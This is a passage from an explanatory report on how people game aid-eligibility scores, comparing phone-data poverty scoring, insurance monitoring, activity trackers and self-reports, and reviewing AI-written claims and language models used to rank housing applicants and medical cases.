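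Simpler methods might do almost as well as the strategy-robust rule. In simulations based on the measured costs, the standard income rule had a typical error of $3.88 when disclosed. Excluding the half of the signals that were easiest to fake reduced the error to $3.60, compared with $3.59 for the strategy-robust rule. But when the rule predicted intelligence, excluding those signals gave a slightly higher error than the standard rule. Repeated retraining took about four rounds to get close to the strategy-robust rule, then got worse again.

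An agency might not need an experiment to estimate the costs either. The researchers asked 13 experts and 158 online workers to predict how Kenyans would respond to payments for different behaviours. The costs implied by their answers correlated at only 0.30 with the measured costs. For income, a rule based on these guesses still achieved most of the possible improvement, with a simulated error of $3.64. For intelligence, the guesses didn't help.

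### Wrong guesses about a hidden rule

The income rule rewarded people for making more calls and sending fewer texts. On average, participants who saw only the offer made about 5 fewer calls and sent 12 more texts than usual, while those who saw the formula made about 14 more calls and sent 17 fewer texts. Any one of these changes could be due to chance, but the pattern was similar across all the characteristics. Only 38.5% of the estimated changes were in the rewarded direction when the formula was hidden, compared with 75.4% when participants could see it.

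If people ignored a hidden rule, their behavior should move in the right direction about half the time. Instead, 21% of the changes under hidden rules were statistically significant and in the wrong direction, while 14% were significant and in the right direction. Some participants seem to have tried to game the rule but guessed wrong, perhaps because they assumed that high earners send a lot of texts.

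Indonesian households guessed correctly that owning a television would count against them, but few people could guess whether sending a text makes them look rich or poor. Passive signals can therefore be hard to game even when they are easy to change, until people learn the formula.

### What disclosure cost

The researchers measured accuracy by comparing what each person received with what they should have received. For a yes-or-no characteristic, such as being married, the right payment was either $10 or nothing. For income, it rose in proportion to earnings, up to a maximum of $10. The typical errors, averaged over all the characteristics, were as follows.

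| | Standard rule | Strategy-robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Expected error if nobody responds | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Actual error, formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Actual error, formula shown | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the formula increased the standard rule's error by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points). An agency that switched to the strategy-robust rule when it did so would have limited the increase to 9.3% (standard error 4.2 percentage points). These figures come from the October 2025 draft. The study has since appeared in volume 116 of the *American Economic Review*, according to EconPapers, and the August 2026 appendix gives the same underlying errors.

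Earlier versions gave different estimates from the same experiment. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) put the costs of disclosure at 23% and about 8%, and *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2023) put them at 17% and 6%. The strategy-robust rule did better each time, but the exact percentages seem to depend on choices in the analysis.

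The 9.3% figure also compares the disclosed strategy-robust rule with the hidden standard rule. For an agency already using the strategy-robust rule in secret, disclosing it would have raised the error from $3.71 to $4.13, or about 11%.

One check makes it less certain how much accuracy is lost by disclosing the formula. The researchers left out participants who had practice because they had already earned money for changing the same behaviours that a later rule used. Without them, the strategy-robust rule still did better than the standard rule when the formula was shown, with an error of $4.11 against $4.68. But the standard rule's error was $5.12 with the formula hidden, so disclosure appeared to make it more accurate, though that estimate is very noisy, with a standard error of $0.45. The experiment therefore gives better evidence that the strategy-robust rule works once people know the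 formula than of how much disclosure reduces accuracy.

The researchers also preferred characteristics for which the two rules differed noticeably, and they acknowledge that these are likely to be more sensitive to gaming than randomly chosen ones. Some measured phone use itself, such as the number of texts a person had sent in their first week. For income, the characteristic closest to need, disclosure raised the standard rule's error by less than 4%, from $3.55 to $3.68. The strategy-robust rule had an error of $3.48 when disclosed, but each disclosed rule had at most 90 weekly observations, so the difference between their errors could easily be due to chance.

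The model of gaming overestimated the standard rule's error after disclosure, predicting $7.78 when the actual error was $4.64. Its prediction for the strategy-robust rule, $4.02, was much closer to the actual $4.13. Björkegren and colleagues suggest that their method works by avoiding weights that encourage gaming, and that it may not need precise estimates of how hard each behavior is to manipulate.

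The researchers lost a week of data when a server failed during the experiment, and a mistake in calculating gaming ability affected the strategy-robust rules until the last week. They estimate that the typical rule used in the field would achieve 90% of the final version's expected improvement, despite this mistake and other differences from the final method.

### Weak predictions and small rewards

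The phone data predicted income poorly even before anyone tried to game them. They explained 2.6% of the variation in income (an R² of 0.026), which reduces the typical error by only about 1.3% compared with paying everyone the same. For intelligence, paying everyone $5 would give an error of about $5, while the expected errors of the standard and strategy-robust rules were between $4.97 and $4.99, with or without gaming. The main danger was therefore that gaming would push payments further from the right amounts than if the agency had ignored phones, since there was little useful information for it to destroy.

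Björkegren and colleagues think the predictions were weak because participants were fairly similar and the app had observed them only briefly. A programme with a more varied population and months of data might predict income much better. Better predictions would justify larger weights, which would give people more reason to game the system.

Participants had little to gain from gaming. Someone who saw the standard income formula and then made 14 more calls and sent 17 fewer texts would have earned about 15 cents extra. Payments for these challenges averaged $3 to $4 a week, most of which didn't depend on gaming. People might put in far more effort for a monthly grant, as the fraudster with 30 SIM cards did for his loans.

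Each challenge lasted a week, so participants had little time to work out a hidden formula by trial and error. By January, only about 970 people were still active in the study. They may have been more interested in the payments than those who left, which would make gaming look more common than it would be among all phone owners.

The experiment also rewarded participants for looking richer, whereas someone applying for aid would want to look poorer. Under the income rules, that would mean making fewer calls, and they could lose work or contact with family as a result. Participants seemed to respond less when the app deducted money for an action than when it paid for one, but few faced deductions. Even if people are reluctant to give up calls, they could make them from a second phone the programme doesn't know about.

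## Passive profiling compared with self-report

The main reason to expect passive signals to resist gaming better than self-reports is that people can't easily tell how each signal affects their score. If Teresa fills in a form with perhaps ten questions, she can see that a lower income would help her. A model that scores her phone records may use a thousand signals, and she would struggle to tell whether an evening text makes her look richer or poorer. Kenyan phone owners who didn't know the formula often guessed wrong.

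People may also have to change their everyday behavior to alter passive signals. BloombergQuint's *Algorithms and Data Could Determine Creditworthiness* (2018) quotes Berg and his collaborators, who studied lending based on the traces people leave online. They point out that some of these traces are costly to manipulate, and that borrowers who tried would have to keep thinking about habits they normally ignore.

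Passive records can also predate the rule that uses them. If a city announces a subsidy in spring and scores applicants on their phone calls from the previous winter, applicants have no chance to change their calling behavior in response.

But people can often change what is recorded about them without changing how they live. Teresa could make her calls from a second SIM card, swap phones with her sister or leave hers at home. Looking needy may be especially easy, since someone who claims to be housebound can leave a fitness tracker in a drawer, while someone who wants it to show 10,000 steps has to move it somehow.

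Passive signals also tend to be less closely related to need, and they give people no chance to explain their circumstances. If Teresa made twice as many calls last month because she was ringing landlords, a model might score her as better off. The city could let her appeal, but her appeal would be a self-report, and she could exaggerate in it as easily as on a form.

### Harder to game but less informative

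Suppose need has a variance of 1 across applicants. A self-report equals true need plus honest error, such as misremembering, with a variance of 0.25. A passive score equals true need plus error with a variance of 4, because phone habits depend on many things besides need. If the errors are unrelated to need, the share of the variation in need that a signal explains is 1 divided by the signal's total variance.

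Once money depends on the self-report and the passive score, people game both. Gaming adds a variance of 1 to the self-report but only 0.25 to the passive score.

| Signal | Variance from error | Variance from gaming | Share explained before gaming | Share explained after gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Passive score | 4.00 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

Gaming reduces the self-report's accuracy by nearly half and barely affects the passive score's, but the self-report still explains more than twice as much of the variation in need. Gaming would have to add a variance of 4, four times the variance of need, to make the self-report as inaccurate as the passive score.

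The agency could also combine the passive profile with the self-report. If their errors are unrelated, the two together explain 0.51 of the variation. The best weight on the self-report also falls from 0.44 to 0.39, which slightly reduces the reward for exaggerating.

The example assumes that people's ability to game the signals is unrelated to their need. Whether or not this is true, choosing between the signals requires knowing both how accurate each one is without gaming and how much accuracy it loses to gaming. Most studies measure only one of these.

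### Drivers who drive better while monitored

Some of the best evidence on how people respond to passive monitoring comes from car insurance. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied a major American insurer's voluntary programme, in which new customers plugged in a device that recorded their driving for up to six months. The insurer told them that it considered mileage, night driving, speed and hard braking, but not how it used these to calculate the discount.

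Jin and Vasserman compared changes in insurance claims among drivers who completed the monitoring with changes among unmonitored drivers. Monitored drivers made about 23% fewer claims during the monitoring period than afterwards. The device was usually in the car for only part of that period, and the researchers estimate that monitoring for the full period would have reduced claims by about 30%.

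These drivers responded even though the formula was hidden, because the insurer had told them which factors counted and everyone knows which way to change them.

The lower number of claims shows that people really did drive more safely. But the insurer wanted to know how they would drive in later years, and the improvement ended when the device was removed.

The scores still predicted claims. After monitoring ended, the fifth of drivers with the best scores had about 60% fewer claims than customers who had declined monitoring, and the fifth with the worst scores had about 40% more.

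These drivers had chosen to take part and could drop out. About 27% of those who started didn't finish, and nearly all of them left during a two-month grace period in which the insurer told them what discount to expect. *The Role of Monitoring Effect in Risk Classification* (Lee, Li and Liu, 2025) uses a year-long randomised experiment with an insurance company and a car rental firm in Asia. In that experiment, monitored drivers cut back on harsh driving, and those with the highest underlying risk cut back most.

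This pattern causes problems even for an insurer that expects people to behave better under monitoring. In the invented figures below, the insurer classes anyone with more than six harsh manoeuvres per 100 km as risky. It knows that monitoring reduces this count by four on average, so it adds four to everyone's result.

| Driver | Usual number | Number while monitored | Insurer's corrected number |
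|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 5 | 9 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 7 |

The insurer now classes all three as risky, although C is a careful driver. The ranking is still right, but the differences are now so small that an ordinary bad week could change it. This may explain how monitoring scores can predict claims, as Jin and Vasserman found, while still putting many drivers in the wrong class.

*The Role of Monitoring Effect in Risk Classification* reports that ignoring the link between drivers' risk and their response to monitoring can more than double the rate of misclassification. Tracking then does worse than the customer profiles insurers used before. Waiting until monitoring ends doesn't fully solve the problem, because most drivers kept some of their better habits afterward and some drove worse than before. Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot study to estimate how strongly different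 kinds of drivers respond, so the insurer can correct for it.

An aid programme rewards people for looking needy, whereas car insurance rewards them for looking like safe drivers, so the same narrowing of scores could happen in the opposite direction. A household that makes 40 calls a week can cut 20 to look poorer, while one that makes five has few to cut. But the insurance studies can't show whether claimants would do this, or how many would find it worth the trouble.

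### Faking a walk

Some insurers also give discounts to customers who exercise. Saeb, Körding and Mohr (2015), in *Making Activity Recognition Robust against Deceptive Behavior*, asked 14 people to fool a phone app that distinguished walking from sitting. Participants tried to make it detect walking while they sat, and sitting while they walked. The phone beeped whenever it detected the true activity, so they could tell what was working. They earned $2 for each successful trial.

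Four participants never fooled the app. Most of the others fooled it more than 95% of the time in their first trial, often by shaking the phone. After each success, the researchers added the faked movements to the app's training data and asked the participant to try again. Cheating became harder, and everyone had failed before the limit of ten rounds.

Retraining a model on one person's cheating is of limited use unless it also helps the model see through other people's. The researchers therefore trained models on 13 participants and tested them on the fourteenth. Models trained only on honest movements identified a cheating person's true activity about 47% of the time, slightly worse than a coin toss. Adding the 13 people's cheating to the training data raised this to about 84%, and the models remained about as good at recognising honest activity. Northwestern University's press release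 *You Can't Fool This Activity Tracker* reports a larger improvement, from 38% to 84%, but the 38% comes from models trained on a single person.

The method works only for tricks that resemble those in the training data. Saeb says in the press release that the system can't recognise a tracker attached to a dog.

In *Real Steps or Not*, Sunwoo Lee (2025) studied "auto-walkers", devices that cost less than $5 and shake a phone to add up to 10,000 steps an hour to its count. Some people use them to earn money from apps that pay for walking. Lee's detector distinguished the devices' movements from human walking almost perfectly, even for devices that weren't in its training data. It needs detailed readings from the phone's motion sensors, so a programme that received only a daily step count couldn't use it.

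Both studies show that a passive signal can be easy to fake until developers have examples of the fakes, which they can use to make faking much harder. Both mainly concern people who want to look active, though. A detector can pick out shaking that doesn't resemble walking, but a phone left on a table produces the same readings whether its owner is ill in bed or out at work.

### Scoring poverty from phone records in Togo

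Togo used phone records to choose who received cash during the COVID-19 pandemic. The government had no up-to-date register of household incomes and no time to build one. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues helped it extend its emergency programme, Novissi, to poor rural areas (*Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data Can Improve the Targeting of Humanitarian Assistance*, 2021).

The programme first chose the country's 100 poorest cantons, its smallest administrative areas, using estimates from satellite images. Researchers then surveyed 8,915 phone users in these areas about their possessions and living conditions. They used the answers to calculate a proxy means test score for each person, and trained a model to predict that score from hundreds of features of the person's phone use. There was enough money for about 29% of the people who registered, so the programme paid those with the lowest predicted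 scores.

In simulations based on the survey, this method missed 53% of the poorest 29% of phone users. The other methods available to the government, such as paying everyone in the poorest districts, missed between 59% and 78%.

The researchers also simulated a national programme using an earlier survey that had measured household consumption in person. The table shows how well each method ranked people by poverty, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

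| Method | Ranking accuracy |
|---|---|
| Proxy means test | 0.85 |
| Ten-question poverty scorecard | 0.81 |
| Phone records | 0.73 |
| Living in a poor area | 0.66–0.68 |
| Total spending on calls and texts | 0.63 |

Asking people about their homes and possessions therefore worked considerably better than studying their phone use. The comparison somewhat overstates the accuracy of the proxy means test, because the researchers fitted it to the same survey, and such formulas become less accurate as they age. More importantly for gaming, the survey took place before Novissi existed, so respondents had no reason to lie to get its money.

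Gaming would narrow the proxy means test's lead over the phone score. The test explained about 48% of the variation in consumption, while the phone score, with a correlation of 0.46, explained about 21%, close to the passive score in the invented example. Even if nobody gamed the phone score, people would have to lie enough to remove more than half of the test's accuracy before the phone score became the better guide.

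In the national simulation, a single question about work did about as well as phone records. A rule that gave priority to farm workers, the poorest occupational group, missed 48% of the poorest people, while phone records missed 50%. People could easily game such a rule if they had to state their occupation after learning about the rule. But Novissi's first phase took occupations from a voter register that officials had updated in late 2019, months before the programme began. Self-reports that people gave earlier for another purpose can therefore be as protected against gaming as old phone records.

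Much of the phone score's accuracy came from where people made their calls. A model that used only location features had a correlation with consumption of 0.42, compared with 0.46 for the full model. Location is hard to fake, since few people will move house to look poorer. But it does little to distinguish neighbours with very different needs, because they make most of their calls from the same place.

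### Did anyone game the Togo score?

Nobody measured whether people gamed the score. Aiken and colleagues argue that people probably had little scope to do so, because the programme ran only once and the formula was complicated. The timing supports this, because the model used phone records from March to September 2020 and the rural expansion began that November. Any change people made after hearing about the expansion came too late to affect those records.

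Some people may still have manipulated their scores. Registration required a voter ID and a SIM card that no one else had registered. Some Togolese use several SIM cards and could in principle have registered the one that made them look poorest, though they would have had to guess which one that was.

Old call records would also offer less protection against manipulation if the programme ran again, because applicants would then know that this year's calls might affect next year's payments. The researchers suggest that a continuing programme might need a model designed to withstand manipulation.

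A continuing programme would need fresh survey answers too. When the model and the phone records were roughly 18 months out of date, the share of selected people who were among the poorest fell by 10 to 14%, which cancelled out nearly all of the method's advantage over selecting people by area. The researchers attribute the decline partly to changes in people's phone use and circumstances, so a score can lose accuracy without anyone gaming it.

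To retrain the model, the government must ask a new sample of people about their possessions. If respondents suspect that their answers affect aid, they may hide some of what they own, as seems to have happened in Indonesia. The retrained phone-based model would then reproduce some of those errors. A passive score relies on self-reports for its training data, even though the people it ranks never fill in a questionnaire.

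### What phone records can predict

Togo is a favourable case. *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, February 2026) applied the same methods to surveys from Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and Togo. The table shows the lowest and highest correlations between predictions and survey answers, and the share of variation that the highest correlation explains.

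| What the model predicted | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation | Most variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 0.20 | 0.59 | 35% |
| Consumption | 0.09 | 0.54 | 29% |
| Mental health | 0.01 | 0.23 | 5% |
| Food security | 0.04 | 0.17 | 3% |
| Income | −0.01 | 0.03 | Under 1% |

Phone records are much better at identifying people who have been poor for a long time than at finding those who can't afford food this month. The records might be useful to a programme for the long-term poor, but an emergency food programme would learn almost nothing from them about individual households.

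The models also did worse when people were similar to one another. In Togo and Côte d'Ivoire, the correlation with assets was 0.44 to 0.60 nationally but 0.32 to 0.37 among rural people. The lower figures are more relevant to aid programmes, which often have to choose between poor people who live near each other. Phone records may still be the best option in these cases, because rules based on location lose even more accuracy when everyone lives in the same kind of place. In Togo's 100 poorest cantons, phone records had a ranking accuracy of 0.70, compared with 0.59 to 0.64 for location.

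These figures don't fully separate the limits of passive data from those of weak training data. The Afghan survey, which had the lowest correlation for assets, covered only 528 households in one province, and predictions in all four countries improved as the researchers added more people. But the largest sample, 5,469 people in Malawi, had a correlation for assets of only 0.42.

### Scores that miss real change

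A person's need can change quickly. Teresa lost her flat last month, but she still lives in the same city and calls the same friends. She could report the loss on a form the same day, while a score based on her phone records might hardly change.

*Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2023) tested whether phone data could detect a change in need. The study used the rural Novissi programme, which randomly assigned 49,083 eligible people to receive money immediately or later. The first group received five monthly payments of about $13 to $15.50. The researchers then surveyed about 9,500 people from both groups by phone.

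People who had received the money reported slightly better food security, mental health and economic status, with improvements of 0.04 to 0.07 standard deviations. One standard deviation is a typical difference between people in the group still waiting for the money. Models trained to predict the same outcomes from phone records produced estimated effects that were mostly close to zero. With a model trained before the payments, the estimate for food security was −0.003 standard deviations, compared with 0.06 in the survey. A model trained afterwards detected a small improvement in mental health, of 0.028 standard deviations.

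The payments did affect how people used their phones. About 22% of the phone features showed a statistically significant difference between the two groups, compared with the roughly 5% expected if the payments had no effect. But these changes didn't help the models predict who was better off.

The survey answers could be biased, since people who have received money might describe their lives more cheerfully, or more gloomily if they hope for another payment. The interviewers limited this risk by not mentioning Novissi until the end of the call, and they didn't know who had been paid. The real effects of the payments were small, so the experiment doesn't show that phone records would fail to reflect a disaster.

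Some questionnaires would also have missed the improvement. The payments had no detectable effect on the proxy means test, which reflects long-term poverty. The outcomes that changed were the ones interviewers asked about directly.

A stable score is hard to interpret. If people try to game a score and it barely moves, it may be hard to manipulate, or it may barely respond to anything, including a lost job. As an extreme example, if a city ranked housing applicants by date of birth taken from official records, hardly anyone could game the ranking, but it would reveal very little about who needed a flat.

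An agency that wants to know whether a passive score is robust would therefore have to test it in two ways. It could pay some people to look needier, then compare how far their scores moved with how far scores moved for people whose circumstances had really worsened. The score would be useful if it moved much more for people who had become needier than for people paid to look that way. The Kenyan experiment measured people's responses to rewards, and the Togolese trial measured a real improvement in welfare, but their results can't be combined into one test because they used different models in different populations.

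### A direct comparison, but not for need

The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from hiring. *Revival of the Cover Letter?*, by Kecht, Kurschilgen and Strobel, reports an online experiment with 400 people from a German university's pool of research participants. Each person first played a game in which they could keep 20 points or contribute some of them to a shared project. The researchers used the contribution to measure how cooperative the person really was. Participants then described themselves in about 3,000 characters and answered a ten-item personality questionnaire.

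After the first game, about a quarter of the participants learned that those who seemed most cooperative would receive €10. The researchers trained one set of models on the other participants' writing and another on their questionnaire answers. The models trained on writing predicted the true cooperativeness of the people with a reason to fake significantly better than the models trained on questionnaire answers.

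This result supports the idea that a signal with many features is harder for people to control than an answer on a questionnaire. But a self-description isn't passive data, because participants wrote it for the people judging them. The group with a reason to fake was also small, with only 79 people after exclusions.

The same experiment also suggests that watching behaviour is not a safe alternative to asking questions. When participants later played the game again, those hoping for the bonus contributed an average of 13.3 points, up from 8.7, while the others contributed about 9 points both times. People changed their behaviour as well as their answers, even though contributing more reduced their own earnings from the game.

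No experiment appears to have made the same comparison for need. Such an experiment would have to measure people's circumstances before they knew about any reward, then offer some of them real money for appearing worse off. Researchers could then compare a questionnaire with a passive score for the same people. The claim that passive data are harder to game than questionnaires is plausible for some signals but untested in the setting where aid agencies would use it.

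### People who leave no data

People without phones can answer questions about their needs, but they have no phone records to score. In Togo's 2018–19 survey, 65% of adults and 85% of households had a phone. Households that gave interviewers a phone number consumed an average of $2.56 per person a day, compared with $1.75 for those that didn't. The accuracy figures for phone-based targeting leave out households like those in the poorer group, some of which may have had a phone but preferred not to share the number.

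The government sent Novissi payments by phone, so people without phones would have missed out under any method of selection. The poverty score also excluded a smaller group, those who had not used their SIM cards recently.

The steps before scoring excluded more poor people than the scoring did. In their targeting study, Aiken and colleagues estimated that about 60% of the poorest 29% of phone users in the eligible areas tried to register and 47% succeeded, so more than half never reached the scoring stage. After scoring, 29% of the original group remained.

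An agency also has to decide how to handle missing data. If it excludes people without phone records, it will miss many of the poorest. If it treats missing records as a sign of poverty, better-off applicants have a reason to hide their phones or apply with a new SIM card. It could assess people without records separately, as Allegheny County does in its housing programme, but it would then have to rely on the kinds of questions passive data were meant to replace.

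### Permission to use the data

People who fill in a form can see what the agency is asking and can leave an answer blank, while people scored from their phone records may not know that the score exists. In Togo, the researchers obtained consent from survey respondents before linking their answers to their phone records, replaced phone numbers with codes, and gave the government only a list of the SIM cards that qualified. But the model also scored every subscriber on the network during the period it covered, including people who had never taken part in a survey.

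Aiken and colleagues recommend that future programmes consider asking for consent before calculating a score, or deleting the data of people who refuse consent when they register. They also call for appeals and other ways to enrol.

Asking for consent changes who provides data. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the average insurance customer disliked being monitored as much as losing $93, and that safer drivers minded less. When people who expect good scores agree to share their data, refusing can suggest that a person expects a bad one. In the insurance market, competition limited this pressure to consent, because the insurer would have lost customers if it had charged unmonitored drivers much more.

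Applicants for a rent subsidy usually have no other source of help. If a city gave priority to applicants who shared their phone records, those whose records made them look poor would agree first, and the city might begin to treat refusal as evidence of hidden wealth. It couldn't tell a woman who refused because she was hiding from a violent partner from someone concealing a second income. The city could protect her by letting people answer questions instead, without penalty, but applicants whose phone records made them look well off would then choose the questions too.

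## Language models as claimants' helpers and as assessors

People usually have to write to correct a score that gets their circumstances wrong, and they also have to write hardship letters and appeals against refusals. A good letter might once have taken Teresa an evening or required a lawyer. A language model, software that reads and writes ordinary text, can draft one in seconds. The city can also use a language model to read the letter and judge how urgent her case is.

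### What better writing is worth

The best evidence on AI-written claims comes from complaints about banks and lenders. Americans can send these to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator that publishes them with the firms' responses. *The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026) analysed 1.13 million complaints from March 2015 to March 2024. A detection program classed almost none as AI-written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but 9.8% by the end of the period. After the release, firms gave some form of relief in 49.3% of the complaints the program classed as AI-written and 39.9% of those it classed as human-written.

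People who use AI may differ from those who don't. To allow for this, Shin and colleagues used two local characteristics linked to greater AI use, which were better internet access and more people speaking a language other than English at home. They estimate that AI help raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9). This assumes that the two characteristics affected relief only through AI use. Neither was clearly linked to relief before ChatGPT, which supports the assumption but doesn't prove it.

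The researchers also ran three online experiments with 1,010 people playing complaint handlers. AI editing made participants more likely to favour a complaint even though the facts stayed the same. AI writing has a smaller effect in appeals to generosity. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), participants gave 13.3% of their bonus after reading AI-written donation appeals and 10.5% after reading human-written ones.

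None of this has to involve gaming. Refusing an eligible person because her letter was confusing is an exclusion error, and clearer writing can correct it. Shin and colleagues found that the people who turned to AI tended to be those who would otherwise have done worse. Without AI, better-off people have an advantage because they are more skilled at claiming. A study summarised in Public Citizen's *Study finds the average successful complaint to the CFPB complaint database* found that people with higher incomes and more education were more likely to ask explicitly for a refund, which a language model can advise anyone to do.

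The War Horse describes an American veteran, Chip, who had never used a computer before going back to school. He used ChatGPT to prepare a disability claim and received the highest rating, which raised his monthly payment by $2,000. People like him might benefit from such help, though he might have received the same rating without it.

The complaint data are limited evidence about allocating by need, partly because the researchers didn't check which complaints were true. A bank can also compensate everyone with a good case, whereas Teresa's city has only 1,000 subsidies to give.

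### More claims, and longer ones

Language models can also increase the number of claims by making them easier to write. The social court in Duisburg, Germany, which hears disputes about benefits, received 1,080 applications for urgent rulings in 2025, up from 705 the year before. Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026) attributes much of this 53.2% rise to AI. Many applicants had no lawyer and used AI to overcome a language barrier or because they couldn't find a specialist. Germany has 1,619 specialist lawyers in social law, compared with 11,314 in employment law, according to figures quoted in a 2026 Bundestag document. The AI-written texts were often extremely long, and some relied on laws or judgments that didn't exist.

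The court's own figures are a reason for some caution. Urgent applications about basic income support rose from 503 to 728 in 2025, but there were 1,273 in 2016. Many urgent cases about assistants for disabled children in nurseries followed a change, unrelated to AI, in how a regional authority approved the assistants. Across the state, ordinary lawsuits in the social courts rose by 9.3% in 2025 but stayed below the level of every year from 2014 to 2021, according to Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026).

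*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases from 11 countries in which officials or other credible sources blamed AI for a surge in the number or complexity of requests. Nine concerned benefits and social protection. In 87% of all the cases, the surge came from people using AI to write text that they then submitted themselves. Most seemed to be acting in good faith, but in Brazil some people tried to get disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates. The paper includes only cases where someone had already blamed AI, so it can't show how common such surges are or how much AI contributed to them. It found no evidence that easier filing had improved claimants' chances in the German social courts, unlike in the American complaints.

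A surge in claims can harm needy people by making them wait longer for a decision, even if every claim is honest. Neue Richtervereinigung (2026), a German judges' association, points out that courts must examine AI-written arguments carefully too, and proposes a simple online application with assistance. Germany's state justice ministers called for measures against AI-written urgent applications in November 2026, and taz reported that these might include a fee. A fee would restore some of the burden that AI removed, but it is an ordeal like Indonesia's queues, and someone applying for basic income support may be unable to pay it.

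### When effort stops being a signal

A reader can infer something about the writer from a letter that took effort to write, whatever the letter says. The clearest study of what happens when that effort disappears is *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025), which examined applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a short proposal and name a price. For each proposal, the study measured how long the worker spent writing it and how closely it fitted the job.

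On a site where workers bid for jobs, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored to the job used to improve a worker's chances as much as bidding $26 less. Bids in the sample ranged from $30 to $250. Before language models became common, employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it reflected effort, and workers who made more effort were more likely to finish the job. After language models spread, tailoring no longer predicted whether a worker would finish the job, and employers valued it much less. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less effort.

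Galdin and Silbert then used the earlier data to simulate a market in which proposals carry no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

The same pattern appeared on a petition platform. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) reports that petitions' average writing-quality score rose from 2.73 to 3.43 after the platform added an AI tool. Better writing had predicted a petition's success before, but afterwards the relationship was weak or even negative.

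A city that reads hardship letters would also lose whatever it could infer from the effort put into them, but this may matter less than in hiring. Effort was informative on Freelancer.com because able workers found it easier to write a good proposal. Needy people often find it harder to write a good letter, because they are ill, exhausted or unused to official language. A polished letter may therefore have been better evidence of education than of hardship.

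In the invented example below, an assessor has two grants to award and scores each letter by adding the need it describes to a bonus of up to 4 points for clear writing. Help with wording gives everyone the full bonus. In the last column, C and D each also use AI to invent a story that describes a need of 10.

| Applicant | True need | Score without AI | AI improves everyone's wording | C and D also invent hardship |
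|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 13 | 13 |
| B | 7 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| C | 6 | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| D | 3 | 6 | 7 | 14 |

Without AI, B loses a grant to C, who needs it less but writes better. When AI helps with the wording, the grants go to A and B. Once C and D start inventing hardship, they get both grants.

In Frankel and Kartik's model, gaming does damage because people differ in their ability and willingness to do it. This helps explain why AI helpers could either reduce or increase that damage. A helper that everyone uses would reduce differences in skill, but some people would still be unwilling to lie. If AI makes lying easy for everyone, that unwillingness becomes one of the main remaining differences, and honest applicants lose out.

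The effect also depends on which kinds of proof become easier to produce. In Zumer and colleagues' framework, honest proof should be easy to produce and false proof hard. A language model makes both true and false letters easier to write, but it doesn't make it easier to change a bank's record of someone's income. A programme that uses letters mainly to decide which of these records to check is therefore less vulnerable than one that scores the letters themselves.

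### Asking a model who needs housing most

Staff who read thousands of letters may want a language model to rank the letters. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, tested such ranking on questionnaires from 1,584 households that sought homelessness services in St. Louis between 2021 and 2024. They repeatedly showed a model the answers of two households, asked which should have priority for longer-term housing, and combined the choices into a ranking. They did this twice with each of two models. They also compared the rankings with scores from the VI-SPDAT, the vulnerability questionnaire the city had used.

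The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship.

| Group | Llama's two rankings | DeepSeek's two rankings | Models' rankings and VI-SPDAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 | −0.19 to 0.12 |
| Families | 0.13 | 0.28 | −0.20 to 0.22 |
| Young people | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.16 to 0.06 |

The VI-SPDAT questionnaire is itself unreliable, so the models' weak match with it doesn't prove that they were wrong. The poor agreement between a model's own two rankings is stronger evidence against the models. A family near the top of one list could easily be near the bottom of the other, although its answers hadn't changed.

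The models were also no better than the VI-SPDAT at predicting which households received intensive help. For single adults, the VI-SPDAT had a ranking accuracy of 0.69, where 0.5 is chance, compared with about 0.62 for Llama and 0.52 for DeepSeek. For families and young people, every method was close to chance. This is a weak test of judgement, since who gets housing also depends on what is available that day.

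Pokharel and colleagues had promised to keep the households' data on their own computers, so they used small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They also tested larger models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0, on ten published pairs of households. These were steadier than the small ones, mostly giving the same answer each time they saw a pair. But without a prediction of each household's future homelessness, they favoured the household at higher risk in some pairs and the one at lower risk in others. Members of the public had been similarly inconsistent in an earlier study. The instructions told the models to consider need and available resources but didn't say how to weigh the two, and a clearer instruction might have helped.

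### Tone, style and facts

A model can also give different answers when someone describes the same problem in different words. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite medical cases. Some rewrites swapped or removed the patient's gender, while others made the language more emotional or hesitant. Five models then decided whether each patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. The majority view of three doctors on the original case counted as the right answer.

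GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time on the original cases, compared with 90.5% for individual doctors. Emotional language reduced GPT-4o's accuracy by about 10 percentage points.

Some rewrites may have changed the medical picture and made a different answer reasonable, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases where the doctors' majority view stayed the same.

| Model | Average change in accuracy, in percentage points |
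|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 |

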